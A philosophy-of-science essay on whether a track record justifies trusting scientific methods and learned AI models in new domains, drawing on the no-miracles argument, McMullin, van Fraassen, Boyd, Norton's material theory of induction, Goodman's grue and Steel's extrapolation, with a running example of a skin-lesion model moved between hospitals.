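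In *Explaining AI's successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) defend the weaker conclusion that success supports the existence of hidden "quasi-representations", things that would count as representations if they were also about their targets. This avoids the dispute over what it takes for something inside a machine to be about anything. The weaker claim is also easier to support, and they say that even an anti-realist could accept it.

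They illustrate the idea with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast the weather from past data. AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026) reports that GraphCast beat the best conventional forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 targets. If some pattern of activity inside GraphCast rose and fell with the strength of a storm, and the model used that pattern to predict tomorrow's wind, the pattern would be a quasi-representation of the storm's strength, whether or not it was about the storm.

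The claim risks being trivial, since any good forecaster must contain something that varies with the weather. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel defend their argument against this charge, but a thin reading of "quasi-representation" still offers little help to someone who wants to use the model in a new domain. They would need to examine the network to learn which features of the weather the model depends on. In a small example from workshop slides by ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, the internal processing in three versions of GraphCast progressed from large-scale features to small-scale ones.

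### Selection and the Wimbledon answer

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen offered an explanation of why scientific theories succeed that doesn't require them to be true. Scientists test theories and discard the ones that fail, so we should expect the remaining theories to be successful.

Jarrett Leplin replied with a comparison to tennis. Tough qualifying rounds explain why the Wimbledon finalists, as a group, are great players, but not why these particular people are great, which has to do with their skill. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel apply this to AlphaFold 2. Its training explains how it came to be good, but if an identical program had appeared on DeepMind's servers without any training, it would predict just as well, and we would still want to know why. Lipton adds that selection and truth are compatible, since a theory may have survived because it passed its tests and passed them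 because it is true.

The reply works only when there is something like skill to explain. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right. Selection fully explains that person's record, so the record is no reason to trust their next guess. The tennis players differ from the coin guessers because they keep winning after the selection is over. For a learned model, the equivalent is success on cases that nobody used to train or choose it.

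Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, argue that even this may not be enough. Philosophers distinguish predicting a fact from accommodating it, which means fitting a theory to a fact already known. Many defenders of the no-miracles argument think only successful predictions need explaining. Pizzochero and Ratti think training selects a model for the patterns in its data, not for individual examples, so a correct answer about a new image is still an accommodation if the image contains only those patterns.

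To illustrate this, they trained a small network to find breast-cancer metastases in images of lymph-node tissue from one Dutch hospital, and tested it on 34,904 images from another that stained its slides differently. The probability that the network scored a randomly chosen cancerous image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one was 0.98 on unseen slides from the first hospital and 0.94 at the second. They then calculated a "prediction score" for each image from the second hospital. This is the average distance, in the network's internal representation, between an image and its nearest neighbours in the training data, scaled so that 0 means the image coincides with training images and 1 means it has nothing in common with them. Using ten neighbours, the median score was 0.11 for images the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. So most of its successes were on images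 close to its training data, and it was more likely to fail on the others. They found similarly low scores for a large protein model.

They conclude that the realist faces a dilemma. If success means genuine prediction, learned models hardly ever achieve it. If it includes correct answers on shifted data, most of these answers are close to accommodations, so training explains them and no miracle is left to explain.

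The second half of this dilemma seems weaker than the first. Training at one hospital can explain success at another only if the patterns the network learned also occur there, and Pizzochero and Ratti attribute the success to patterns of metastasis that both hospitals share. That is close to what the realist wanted to show. Their measure of familiarity also depends on what the network has learned. If the network had learned to ignore staining, images from the second hospital would count as familiar for that reason, and their low score would be a sign that the network had found the right structure.

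They do accept that success under a shift is better evidence than success in the setting where the model was trained. A network that relied on the first hospital's staining would have done just as well on that hospital's unseen slides, but probably not at the second hospital. This is another form of Lipton's tracking test. Hospital B's managers can look for a record from several hospitals with different equipment, which is better evidence that a model has learned about disease than a longer record from one hospital.

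### Does the argument add anything?

Lipton objects that the no-miracles argument only repeats evidence that scientists have already weighed. He also points out that any successful theory has rivals, at least in principle, that make the same successful predictions. If one of them were true, that would explain the success equally well. Scientists have reasons for preferring one theory to another, but the no-miracles argument leaves those reasons out because it is an inference from success alone to truth.

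The frequency version has a partial answer, because the record of other theories in the field is additional evidence. But that record is evidence of how often theories succeed, and using it to infer whether they are true requires the 0.1 figure, which has not been measured.

Boge (2018), in *An argument against global no miracles arguments*, raises a different objection to the frequency version. Nuclear physicists use several models of the atomic nucleus. Some successful predictions depend on assuming that its particles interact strongly, while others depend on assuming that they hardly interact. These models contradict each other, so at most one can be true, and their probabilities of being true can't add up to more than 1. If the field's high success rate gave each of two such models a probability of 0.75, the total would be 1.5. At least in this field, then, success can't be as good a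 sign of truth as the frequency version needs.

The objection has less force against the AI version because accuracy, unlike truth, isn't exclusive. A street map and an underground map of the same city can both be accurate about different things. But this means that calling a model accurate doesn't settle what it is accurate about. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in which two models give the right answer for every possible input but work differently inside, and only one matches the structure of the phenomenon. No record of their outputs could show which one it is.

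Researchers can study a network's internal activity as well as its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the no-miracles argument twice, first to the network and then to people's explanations of it. A network that generalises well has probably captured something real. If an explanation of the network then correctly predicts the activity at each successive layer, and experiments that alter this activity confirm that it has the role the explanation gives it, the explanation is probably close to how the network works. The second use seems better supported, because testing the intermediate steps gives researchers many more chances to catch a false explanation. It still needs a prior, because researchers who try enough explanations may find a false one that fits.

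### Captured structure in a new domain

Even if a model's success shows that it has captured real structure, its performance in a new domain still depends on whether the same structure holds there. GraphCast may have captured a great deal about the Earth's atmosphere, but that would be no reason to use it to forecast weather on Mars.

Real structure can also be temporary. The pneumonia network that rated asthma patients as low-risk had learned a real pattern, but the pattern depended on the care those patients were receiving. Knowing that it was real would not have protected them if that care had been withdrawn.

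A model can fail in a new domain even if the structure it has learned stays the same. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that deep learning systems often contain internal models that track real regularities, but that understanding also requires stable principles connecting the internal model to the thing it models. A network that has learned exactly what melanoma looks like can still fail at hospital B if the camera there distorts colours.

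## The view that explanatory reasoning works only because the world happens to suit it

The no-miracles argument starts from a theory's observable success and infers something unobservable that would explain it. Scientists often reason this way about their own subjects. Ernan McMullin (1984), in *A Case for Scientific Realism*, gives the example of Galileo, who explained the pattern of light and shade on the full moon by supposing that the moon has mountains and seas. This kind of reasoning, called retroduction, has been very successful since then. McMullin was one of its firmest defenders, but he thought it works because of a fact about our world that could have been otherwise. If he was right, its success in one subject does not guarantee that it will work in another.

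### From Peirce to McMullin

Philosophers had long divided scientific reasoning into deduction, which draws out what the premises already imply, and induction, which generalises from observed cases. In the nineteenth century, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued that science needs a third kind, which he called abduction, hypothesis or retroduction at different times. For example, physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules. Someone had to think of that explanation, because nobody could deduce molecules from the feel of a hot iron or find them by touching more hot irons.

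Peirce also changed his view of how abduction, deduction and induction fit together, as McMullin (2013) recounts in *The Inference that Makes Science*, a reprint of a 1992 lecture. Early on, Peirce treated them as more or less independent. Later he treated them as stages of a single inquiry, in which abduction supplies a hypothesis, deduction works out what people should observe if it is true, and induction tests it. He advised scientists to start with whichever hypothesis is easiest to test. That is good advice if abduction only picks out what to investigate, but ease of testing is no reason to think a hypothesis true.

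McMullin thought Peirce had left it unclear whether abduction meant inventing a hypothesis or judging it, so he distinguished abduction from retroduction. He used "abduction" for coming up with a plausible, testable cause, and "retroduction" for the whole process of proposing a cause, working out its consequences, testing them and dealing with whatever doesn't fit. This process can take decades. If it goes well, scientists affirm that something like the proposed cause exists.

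### How geologists arrived at moving plates

McMullin's best example is the theory of plate tectonics. Geologists had long known that the west coast of Africa and the east coast of South America have strikingly similar rock layers and fossils. In 1915 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been in contact and had drifted apart. This also explained why some of the great rock folds in Europe resemble those in North America. But the ocean floor is harder than the continents, and nobody could explain how the continents had cut through it, so most geologists didn't accept the idea.

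In the 1960s, new evidence that the sea floor was spreading led Harry Hess and others to change the hypothesis and propose that vast plates move, carrying both the continents and the sea floor, so the continents don't have to cut through anything. If two plates pull apart, lava should well up between them, and its magnetism should depend on the Earth's magnetic field at the time. Geologists could use this to date the lava and chart how the plates had separated. They found dated strips of sea floor running parallel to the mid-ocean rifts, which won most of them over. If two plates collide, one should slide under the other, which may be pushed up into a mountain range.

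McMullin calls this quality of a theory "fertility". It includes predicting new kinds of fact, but he puts more weight on a theory's power to suggest how to repair and extend it. Wegener's hypothesis suggested plates without logically implying them, as a good metaphor suggests more than it states. McMullin argues that this history would make no sense if the hypothesis had no bearing on what really lies beneath us. A formula that only summarised the matching fossils would have given nobody a reason to ask what happens when plates collide.

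McMullin concludes that a theory's long success gives some reason, though not a conclusive one, to believe that something like its hidden structures exists. He still has to account for successful theories whose hidden structures turned out not to exist. The philosopher Larry Laudan guessed that there have been half a dozen of these for every successful theory that we still think describes real things. McMullin replies that his argument covers only theories that have described a hidden structure in increasing detail over a long period, and to which that structure is essential. He thinks this excludes most of Laudan's examples, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy.

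The ether is a harder case. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves, like other waves, must travel through something, and James Clerk Maxwell was confident that this ether existed. McMullin says the ether was an addition that Maxwell's equations didn't support, "as we now see", but Maxwell didn't see this. If scientists can tell only afterwards which parts of a theory were responsible for its success, the record of retroduction looks better in hindsight than it would have looked to the people relying on it.

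### What separates retroduction from its neighbours

Suppose geologists had compared the fossils at twenty places along the two coasts and found a match each time. By induction, they would expect a match at the twenty-first. Comparing more places would make them more confident of the pattern, but it would never lead them to the idea that plates move. For McMullin, induction produces laws, which state regularities among things people can observe, perhaps with instruments. Retroduction produces theories, which explain those regularities. He writes of laws that "they are the questions, not the answers". The gas laws, for example, describe how gases behave, but explaining that behavior requires a theory about what gases consist of.

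Retroduction also differs from inference to the best explanation, at least in its simplest form, which tells people to believe the best available explanation. McMullin thought this rule was easy to criticise. One problem is that the best available explanation may still be bad, because nobody has thought of the right one yet. In 1915 continental drift may well have been the best explanation of the matching coasts, but anyone who simply accepted it would have believed that continents cut through the ocean floor. Geologists did better by treating the objection to this idea as a problem to solve.

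McMullin's version is more believable for this reason, but harder to apply. He accepts that retroduction has no fixed rules. Scientists judge a theory by its coherence, fertility and fit with observation, and they can disagree for a long time about how well it does, so nobody can say exactly when a retroduction has succeeded.

### The claim of 1984

According to McMullin's central claim in the 1984 essay, the history of science taught us that retroduction "works in the world we have and with the senses we have", which he calls "a contingent fact, as far as I can see". History did not have to teach us that retroduction gives plausible knowledge of causes, he says, because "we already knew this on logical grounds". He thinks there could be a universe whose observable regularities had no explanation in hidden structures, and that retroduction would not work there. Until the eighteenth century,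 nobody had a strong empirical case that our own universe was not like that.

In such a universe, gases could expand when heated, as they do here, without being made of molecules or anything else that would explain this. The inhabitants could learn the gas laws by induction and use them to build engines. Those who looked for a mechanism might invent one that fitted everything known so far, but it would not tend to lead to further discoveries. McMullin's phrase about our senses allows for another kind of failure, in which hidden structures exist but have no effects we could ever detect.

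In the seventeenth century it was reasonable to fear that our universe was like one of these. John Locke concluded that a science of bodies might never be possible, because he saw no secure way to reason from the qualities people observe to the tiny parts that produce them. Scientists gained confidence later, from work such as the atomic theory of the early nineteenth century. McMullin says that they discovered how much their causal hypotheses could achieve just as surely as they discovered the planet Neptune.

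Parts of our own universe may resemble the imagined one. Physicists can predict how quickly a large sample of radioactive atoms will decay, but not when a particular atom will. Einstein hoped that a deeper theory would restore the determinism of classical physics. McMullin thinks the world could have been as Einstein hoped, but that physicists have found it isn't. The result he relies on, John Bell's theorem of 1964, excludes only hidden variables that act locally, so the question is not fully settled. But McMullin says realism would survive even if the decay of individual atoms had no hidden explanation, because realism is a claim about what has happened in much of past science and not about every regularity.

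The contingency therefore matters within our world as well as between possible worlds. Retroduction has worked in geology, astrophysics and molecular biology, but McMullin warns that "one has to be wary" of taking this as support for it throughout natural science. Electrons, for example, are much less like familiar objects than continents are. Newton had made it a rule that the smallest parts of matter have the same basic properties as the bodies we can see, and McMullin calls this "never more than a pious hope".

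### Van Fraassen's reply

Van Fraassen thought that by admitting this contingency, McMullin had undermined his own case. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Retroduction leads to truth only if the world is suitable, meaning that what we observe has hidden causes of a kind we can find.
2. The world might not have been suitable, so logic alone cannot show that it is.
3. McMullin infers that it is suitable from the history of science, because he thinks nothing else would explain why retroduction has succeeded.
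4. That inference is itself a retroduction, so we can trust it only if we already have reason to think that the world is suitable.

McMullin's defence is thus rule-circular. Van Fraassen grants that some circles are harmless. Logicians can use classical logic to prove that classical logic never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and people still understand logic better for having worked through the proof. But nobody who gives this proof adds that there could be a universe in which logic leads from truth to falsehood. McMullin does say that there could be a universe in which retroduction fails, so he can't use the comparison with logic to excuse the circle.

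McMullin might fall back on his "logical grounds." Van Fraassen objects that these would have to be reassuring enough to make up for the admission that explanatory reasoning works only contingently, and McMullin mentions them only in passing.

Van Fraassen's argument depends on what it means for retroduction to work. It could mean that scientists who propose hidden structures keep producing fertile theories, ones that survive tests and lead to new discoveries. It could also mean that those theories are roughly true about what is hidden. Historians can establish that the theories are fertile without using retroduction, so if McMullin's contingent fact is only that, he can know it without circular reasoning. But then he needs his logical grounds to justify inferring that fertile theories are true, and he has hardly said what those grounds are. Van Fraassen's objection is strong against the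 claim that retroduction reaches the truth, but much weaker against the claim that it is a productive way to do research.

There is also some evidence that doesn't depend on retroduction, because scientists have sometimes observed what they had previously only inferred. McMullin mentions the mid-ocean rifts, which geologists checked directly after their theory had predicted them. Cases like this give retroduction a track record in the strict sense, with independent checks. Van Fraassen has no objection to conclusions about things people could in principle go and see, such as the moons of Jupiter, but he has doubts about conclusions concerning things they could never see, such as electrons. Extending the track record from rifts to electrons assumes that retroduction works as well for things nobody can ever observe as for things that later come into view, just as reasoning from British ravens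 to Arctic ones assumes that the two are alike.

Van Fraassen has no objection to scientists continuing to propose theories. He thinks rationality requires people to avoid methods that are bound to fail, such as holding contradictory beliefs. Beyond that, he thinks we can only keep using our methods and hope that the world continues to suit them.

### Does the reply also undercut induction?

Van Fraassen's argument works just as well against induction, since Hume's problem is that attempts to justify induction are circular in the same way. The comparison with logic also fails for induction, because we can easily imagine a universe in which induction stops working.

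In *On Induction*, Bertrand Russell gives the example of a man who regularly feeds a chicken and then wrings its neck. He concludes that we must either accept the principle of induction for its "intrinsic evidence" or give up any justification for our expectations about the future.

Van Fraassen seems willing to accept this, since he thinks induction only appears to offer an objective way to reach certainty. His position is consistent, but his reply then gives no special reason to doubt hidden structures. Anyone who uses it to doubt that electrons exist, while still trusting that the sun will rise tomorrow, needs a further argument.

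When an induction fails, people can usually find out by waiting, but a false theory about electrons might never be exposed, because a rival theory can describe the hidden facts differently and still make exactly the same predictions about everything observable. Boyd (1983), in *On the Current Status of the Issue of Scientific Realism*, takes this to be the main argument for empiricism, the view that science can give us knowledge only of what we can observe. Boyd is a realist and thinks that empiricists can't reject knowledge of hidden things and still keep ordinary scientific induction.

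### Boyd on why methods are reliable

Boyd's reason is that scientists use theories about hidden things even when they generalise about observable ones. Any finite set of observations fits infinitely many generalisations. If every copper bar tested so far has expanded when heated, that fits both the generalisation that copper always expands when heated and the generalisation that it does so only until the year 2100. Scientists take only a few of these generalisations seriously, and Boyd argues that they choose the ones that are plausible given what they already believe about the underlying causes. They also rely on theory to design experiments and to decide what their instruments measure.

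It is surprising, then, that these methods predict so well. If the background theories were badly wrong, methods based on them should go wrong too. Boyd's explanation is that the theories are approximately true in the respects that matter. Good theories help scientists build good instruments, which they use to improve the theories, and so on.

The theories don't need to be right about everything. In *Realism, Approximate Truth, and Philosophical Method*, Boyd points out that biologists before Darwin were wrong about what a species is. They thought an animal belonged to a species because of its own properties, whereas biologists now think of a species as a family of populations. But they classified animals well enough to learn a great deal about them, and Boyd thinks this knowledge helps explain why Darwin's contemporaries could assess his theory reliably.

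For Boyd, as for McMullin, the reliability of scientific reasoning is therefore a matter of fact, and Boyd writes that "the epistemology of empirical science is an empirical science". Scientific methods are a guide to the world because the theories behind them happen to be roughly right, just as good eyesight is a guide because eyes happen to respond to the world in the right way. Any set of rules for going beyond the evidence would be unreliable if certain facts were different.

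Arthur Fine objected, much as van Fraassen did, that Boyd defends realism as the best explanation of why scientific methods work, when empiricists reject exactly this kind of inference. Boyd answers that we should compare the two sides' whole accounts of science rather than judge this inference in isolation. He argues that inferring hidden causes, unlike reading palms, starts out respectable, and only the empiricist's argument casts doubt on it. If that argument also undermines the inductions about observable things that the empiricist wanted to keep, Boyd thinks we should reject it.

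An empiricist could answer with a track-record argument. Scientific methods have predicted observable events well, whatever the reason, so we can expect them to keep doing so. Boyd objects first that treating past predictions as evidence about future ones already requires a judgement that depends on theory. His second objection is that the empiricist has to specify which method has the good record. Scientists have made only finitely many decisions, and infinitely many methods would have led to the same ones. For instance, physicists change how they measure a quantity when their best theory of it changes. This rule has worked well, but so has every other rule that would have made the same changes so far. Scientists prefer the usual rule because they think the best theory is probably right about the quantity, and an empiricist can't give that reason.

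The second objection is stronger. It applies the reference-class problem again, this time to methods, and it affects anyone who appeals to the record of "the scientific method" without saying what that method is. The first objection seems to claim too much, because people predicted sunrises successfully long before they had a true theory of the solar system. Boyd allows for such cases by saying that people can find useful categories by chance, and that his argument concerns the powerful and precise methods of mature sciences. Neither objection does much to weaken van Fraassen's reply to McMullin, which gives up the assurance that Boyd accuses empiricists of losing. Boyd can still complain that van Fraassen leaves the success of science unexplained.

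### Subjects where nobody has tried the method

McMullin's view gives scientists a reason to try retroduction on a subject where nobody has used it, but not a reason to believe their first explanation. The record in geology shows that hidden structures explain a lot in our world, but it doesn't show that they explain the regularities in the new subject. The scientists would have to find out by proposing structures and seeing whether these lead to further discoveries. Failure would be hard to interpret, because it might mean there is no hidden structure to find or that nobody has had the right idea yet. More than a century passed between Locke's pessimism and the atomic theory of the early nineteenth century. If geologists had given up after the first objection to Wegener, they would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the Earth.

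Van Fraassen would also let people in a new science try explanatory reasoning, but on his view success in other sciences gives them no assurance that it will work. On the same view, geologists have no assurance about next year's geology either. His reply to McMullin therefore doesn't explain why people should be more cautious in a new science than in an old one, unless he adds something about how the two differ.

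Boyd thinks scientists entering a new subject should ask whether they already have roughly true theories that bear on it. Biologists who investigated the structure of the gene could draw on what chemists knew about molecules, so they began with reliable methods. Where scientists have no such theories, following the scientific method carefully can't make up for the lack, because the method is reliable only where the theories behind it are roughly true. Boyd says that a field's first successful theories should be seen as "the beginnings of successful methodology within the field, not as consequences of it". Finding those first theories takes some luck. So a method's excellent record in one science may be no guide to how it will do in another that can't use the same theories.

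Psychology shows how hard it can be to transfer a method. Boyd notes that behaviourists, reductionists and functionalists disagreed about what a scientific foundation for psychology would look like. A psychologist who wanted to imitate physics would first have to know which features of physics made it successful. If Boyd is right, these include physicists' theories about matter, which a psychologist might have no use for.

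## The view that facts about each domain license the inference

Boyd thinks a scientific method is reliable only where the theories behind it are roughly true. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), the philosopher of science John Norton takes a similar view of every inductive inference. He argues that facts about the subject matter, rather than universal rules, make an induction good. Those facts hold only in particular domains, hence his slogan, "All induction is local." If he is right, we can't tell from a track record alone whether it will carry over to a new domain.

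### Bismuth and wax

Norton compares two inferences of the form "some As are B, so all As are B": some samples of bismuth, a metallic element, melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. Chemists publish the melting points of elements after measuring only a few samples, but nobody should do the same for wax. This is because samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for many different mixtures of hydrocarbons. In Norton's terms, the fact about elements licenses the first inference, and no fact licenses the second. The fact about elements has exceptions, such as sulphur, which has several solid forms with different melting points.

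Adding that the As must be uniform does not save the general rule. Samples of bismuth differ in shape, weight and location, so we have to say in what respect they must be uniform. The rule is circular if we say "in whatever makes the inference work", and if we instead name what determines a melting point, it contains some chemistry and no longer applies to everything. Norton thinks every proposed rule of induction has this problem.

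Norton's best example, in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference* (2022), is Marie Curie's work on radium chloride. After years of work she had a tenth of a gram, and from this one sample she announced what crystals of radium chloride look like. Haüy's Principle licensed the inference. Under this principle, which nineteenth-century chemists had worked hard to establish, each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic crystal form. The principle covers the shape of crystals but not their location, so it didn't license her to infer that all radium chloride is in Paris.

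Exact copies of a network do the same calculations, so hospital B can expect its copy to give the same output as hospital A's for the same photograph, just as pure samples of bismuth melt at the same temperature. But the model's accuracy also depends on the patients, the diseases and the camera, which can vary among "photographs of skin" just as melting points vary among substances called "wax".

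Norton's view therefore suggests spending the managers' money on finding out whether hospital B's camera shows redness in the same way, rather than on checking more cases at hospital A. It is very hard to judge how risky "some, therefore all" is in general, but people can investigate a particular fact about a camera, and if they are unsure of it, they know what to look into next.

### How a fact can make a short record enough

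Suppose a sequence begins 1, 3, 5, 7. If these are the odd numbers, the next is 9. If they are the odd primes with 1 included, the next is 11. If they are the first decimal digits of 359/2645, the next is 2. As with Boyd's copper bars, more observations of the same kind would not settle which number comes next.

Now suppose that the numbers are the distances a falling body covers in successive equal intervals of time, as in Galileo's law of fall. Galileo also knew that the pattern is the same whatever interval one chooses. If we double the interval, the distances become 1 + 3 = 4, 5 + 7 = 12 and 9 + 11 = 20, which are again in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5. Norton points out that this condition is very demanding, because only laws on which the total distance is proportional to some power of the time, *t*^*p*, satisfy it. On any such law, the distance covered in the second interval is 2^*p* − 1 times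 the distance covered in the first. The measured ratio is 3, so *p* = 2, and the later distances must be 5, 7, 9 and so on. Two measurements are therefore enough to fix the law if we know that the pattern is the same for any interval. The proof that only power laws qualify needs mathematics that Galileo didn't have, but he could check that his own law satisfied the condition.

People who fit curves often say that they chose the simplest one. Norton (2026), in *Applications of small-e empiricism*, argues that "simplest" usually stands in for something they already know about the system. They fit tides with sines and cosines because tides recur, and they start with a straight line for the pressure and density of a gas because they expect the two to be roughly proportional. Training a network is a kind of curve fitting on a much larger scale. On this view, a developer who prefers the simpler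 of two equally accurate networks needs some reason to think that simplicity of that kind suits the domain.

Norton thinks probability theory needs a licence too, rather than being a universal rule of induction. At hospital A, the random choice of cases licenses the use of Hoeffding's inequality. Bayes' theorem gives no answer until someone supplies the probabilities, as the no-miracles argument showed, and Norton thinks these have to come from facts about the domain. A Bayesian can accept both points and still hold that the theorem is universal. The disagreement matters little for hospital B, because both sides agree that its managers need facts about the hospital to get a useful answer.

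### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that a perfect record supports incompatible predictions unless something determines which categories people use to describe it. His example uses an invented word, "grue". With 2100 as the cut-off date, an object is grue if someone examines it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, one first examined in 2101 will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. Examining more emeralds now doesn't help, because each new green one fits both generalisations.

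The form of a word's definition doesn't show whether the word is suitable for induction. Goodman illustrated this by defining "bleen" as the reverse of "grue", so that it means blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise". They could then object that the definition of "green" mentions a date, just as we might object to "grue".

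Hypotheses like this can be true of learned models. The record at hospital A fits the hypothesis that the model is usually right about photographs of skin, but it fits just as well the hypothesis that the model is usually right about photographs from hospital A's camera and usually wrong about others. The model that told wolves from huskies by the snow also had a good record, and the second kind of hypothesis came much closer to describing what it could do.

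Goodman thought people should prefer words like "green" because they have used them in many past predictions. W. V. O. Quine thought "green" was preferable because green things form a natural kind, a real grouping in nature. Norton replies that we have no general account of natural kinds, and that scientists discover which groupings matter by doing science. He adds that even "green" is a poor choice for emeralds. Gemologists call the mineral beryl "emerald" only if impurities have coloured it green, so "all emeralds are green" is true by definition. Crystallographers took a long time to find the short list of other properties that they could generalise about such minerals.

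Li (2023), in *Machines Learn Better with Better Data Ontology*, applies Goodman's riddle to training data. A data ontology is the set of categories that people use to turn information into data. Li finds three problems in the riddle and matches each to a known problem in machine learning. Many results may fit the same data equally well, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. Those results may make opposite predictions, which is the problem of underspecification. Under the No Free Lunch theorem, no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all equally possible datasets and tasks.

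A small case shows why the theorem holds. Suppose that three new photographs each show either a mole or a melanoma, so there are eight possible sets of right answers. Whatever a model outputs for any one photograph, it will be right in four of the eight. Its average success rate is therefore 50%, even if it was right on 980 of the last 1,000 cases. This calculation gives all eight possibilities equal weight, which ignores everything known about skin disease. Facts about skin disease make some of the possibilities far more likely than others, which is why some models are better than others.

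Li proposes designing the categories to fit what people already know about the phenomenon, and gives examples from climate science. In dermatology, developers might label each photograph with the treatment the patient received. Those labels would depend on hospital A's prescribing habits, so success at predicting them might mean little at hospital B. Success with labels based on biopsies would be more likely to carry over. Good labels solve only part of the problem, though. "Wolf" and "husky" are good categories in zoology, but the model still learned to detect snow, because a network forms many categories during training that its developers don't choose.

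### Projecting a method's record

Hetzroni argues in *Theory Construction and The Projectability of Meta-Inductive Arguments* that Goodman's riddle also applies to the track records of methods. Physicists and economists often defend a new theory by saying they built it the same way as earlier successful ones. But any two theories are similar in some ways, and most similarities are irrelevant. For example, the success of theories built in past leap years is no reason to expect success from theories built in 2028, which is also a leap year.

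Hetzroni calls a class of methods projectable if past success with some of its members is a reason to expect success with others. He thinks the members must at least share something that demonstrably contributed to the earlier successes. This shared element has to connect the method with evidence or, failing that, with some plausible feature of the world, so a piece of mathematics or a way of talking is not enough alone.

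He illustrates this with differential equations, which describe how quantities change from moment to moment. They work well in physics, and scientists later applied them to biology and economics. One explanation of their success is that the present state of a physical system causes the state that immediately follows. If so, they should also work for other systems of this kind, such as populations of predators and prey that continually affect each other's numbers, but less well for salmon, whose generations don't overlap. Biologists do model salmon in discrete steps. Someone who explained the success of differential equations only by their elegance or persuasiveness could not predict this limit.

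The dispute over string theory is a harder case. The theory is an attempt to unify gravity with the other forces, and physicists have no practical way to test it directly. The philosopher Richard Dawid argues that the record of its research programme still gives it some support. The Standard Model of particle physics has been extremely successful, and string theory extends some of the same strategies, including the use of certain mathematical symmetries to unify forces. Dawid combines this argument with others and doesn't offer it as a substitute for experiment.

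Hetzroni accepts that such an argument could work, but says its defenders have to specify what physicists did right the first time. He shows that the answer matters, because physicists have described the role of symmetry in their established theories in several ways, which agree about those theories but can lead to different new ones. Ryoyu Utiyama and Tom Kibble could both cite the success of symmetry arguments, but they applied different versions of the approach to gravity. Utiyama, in 1956, aimed to recover Einstein's general relativity. Kibble, in 1961, got a theory in which space-time can twist as well as curve, so it differs slightly from Einstein's, though the difference is practically undetectable at present.

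Hetzroni's requirement seems right, and it weakens Dawid's argument considerably. Experiments repeatedly corrected physicists as they developed the Standard Model. If that correction was a large part of what they did right, string theorists share the mathematics of the earlier work but not the main reason for its success. But the requirement is easier to use to criticize an argument than to support one. Hetzroni has no general test for which features contributed to a success, and expects people to work this out case by case. They will usually do so with hindsight, as physicists did when they decided that Maxwell's theory had never needed the ether.

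### From rats to people

Biologists and social scientists often have to decide whether results from one population hold in another. Toxicologists, for example, test chemicals on animals such as rats because they can't ethically test them on people. But to know that rats are a good guide to people, they seem to need to know already how the chemical affects people, which would make the animal tests unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle and tries to escape it in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

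Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from moulds that grow on crops such as maize and peanuts. It readily causes liver cancer in rats, but mice are much more resistant. The two records conflict, and testing more rats or mice won't show which to apply to people, so researchers studied how the poison works. Liver enzymes turn it into a reactive compound that damages DNA, and other enzymes can neutralise that compound before it does. Mice neutralise it much more effectively than rats do. Human liver tissue is more like that of rats in this respect, so rats are the better guide.

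Steel calls this procedure comparative process tracing. Researchers learn the mechanism in the animal, then compare it with the human one only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in a way that matters. Sometimes they can skip the early stages, because any early difference that affects the outcome should also show up later. This escapes the circle because researchers can learn enough about people from tissue samples without first knowing how many would get cancer. They still need to know which stages are likely to differ, and the procedure fails if the mechanism can reach the outcome by a route that bypasses the stages they compared.

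Hospital B's managers could do something similar before anyone checks a diagnosis there, by running the model on their own photographs and comparing its internal activity with its activity on hospital A's. Pizzochero and Ratti's prediction score is a comparison of this kind. A close match would be encouraging but not conclusive. If the model has learned to ignore a feature that distinguishes a disease found only at hospital B, its activity on photographs of that disease may still resemble its activity on hospital A's photographs.

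Nancy Cartwright, another philosopher of science, points out that a cause produces its effect only when certain other conditions hold, which she calls support factors. Striking a match, for example, lights it only if there is oxygen. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), she and Jeremy Hardie discuss a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that gave young children extra food and taught their mothers about nutrition. It appeared to reduce malnutrition, but a similar programme in Bangladesh had little effect. One explanation is that many Bangladeshi mothers didn't control what their children ate, because men did the shopping and mothers-in-law had authority over the kitchen. Families may also have given the extra food to other members or served it in place of the child's usual meals.

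Even excellent evidence from Tamil Nadu could omit the fact that mattered, which was who did the shopping, because nobody running a trial there had to ask. Cartwright and Hardie advise policymakers to identify what helped a programme succeed where it was tried and then check whether they have it too. Hospital A might have a nurse who retakes every blurred photograph. She would not appear in the model's record, but the model might do much worse at a hospital without such a nurse.

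### A regress of facts

The main objection to Norton is that his licensing facts need support of their own. We trust the inference about bismuth because elements are generally uniform. But that is itself a generalisation from observed samples, so another fact must license it, and so on. De Grefte describes three possibilities in *Epistemic Benefits of the Material Theory of Induction*. If the chain ends in bare observations, it is hard to see how they could license the first generalisation. If it ends in a general fact, nothing licenses that fact. If it never ends, it is unclear whether it supports anything. Thomas Kelly illustrated the problem with a person who so far knows only particular observations. To make a first inference beyond them, this person would need to know a general fact, but by assumption knows none.

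Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, replies that people can begin by adopting the general fact provisionally, as a guess, and using it to make further inferences. They must then find independent support for it or give up what they inferred from it. In a mature science, the facts support one another like the stones of an arch, and the whole structure rests on observation.

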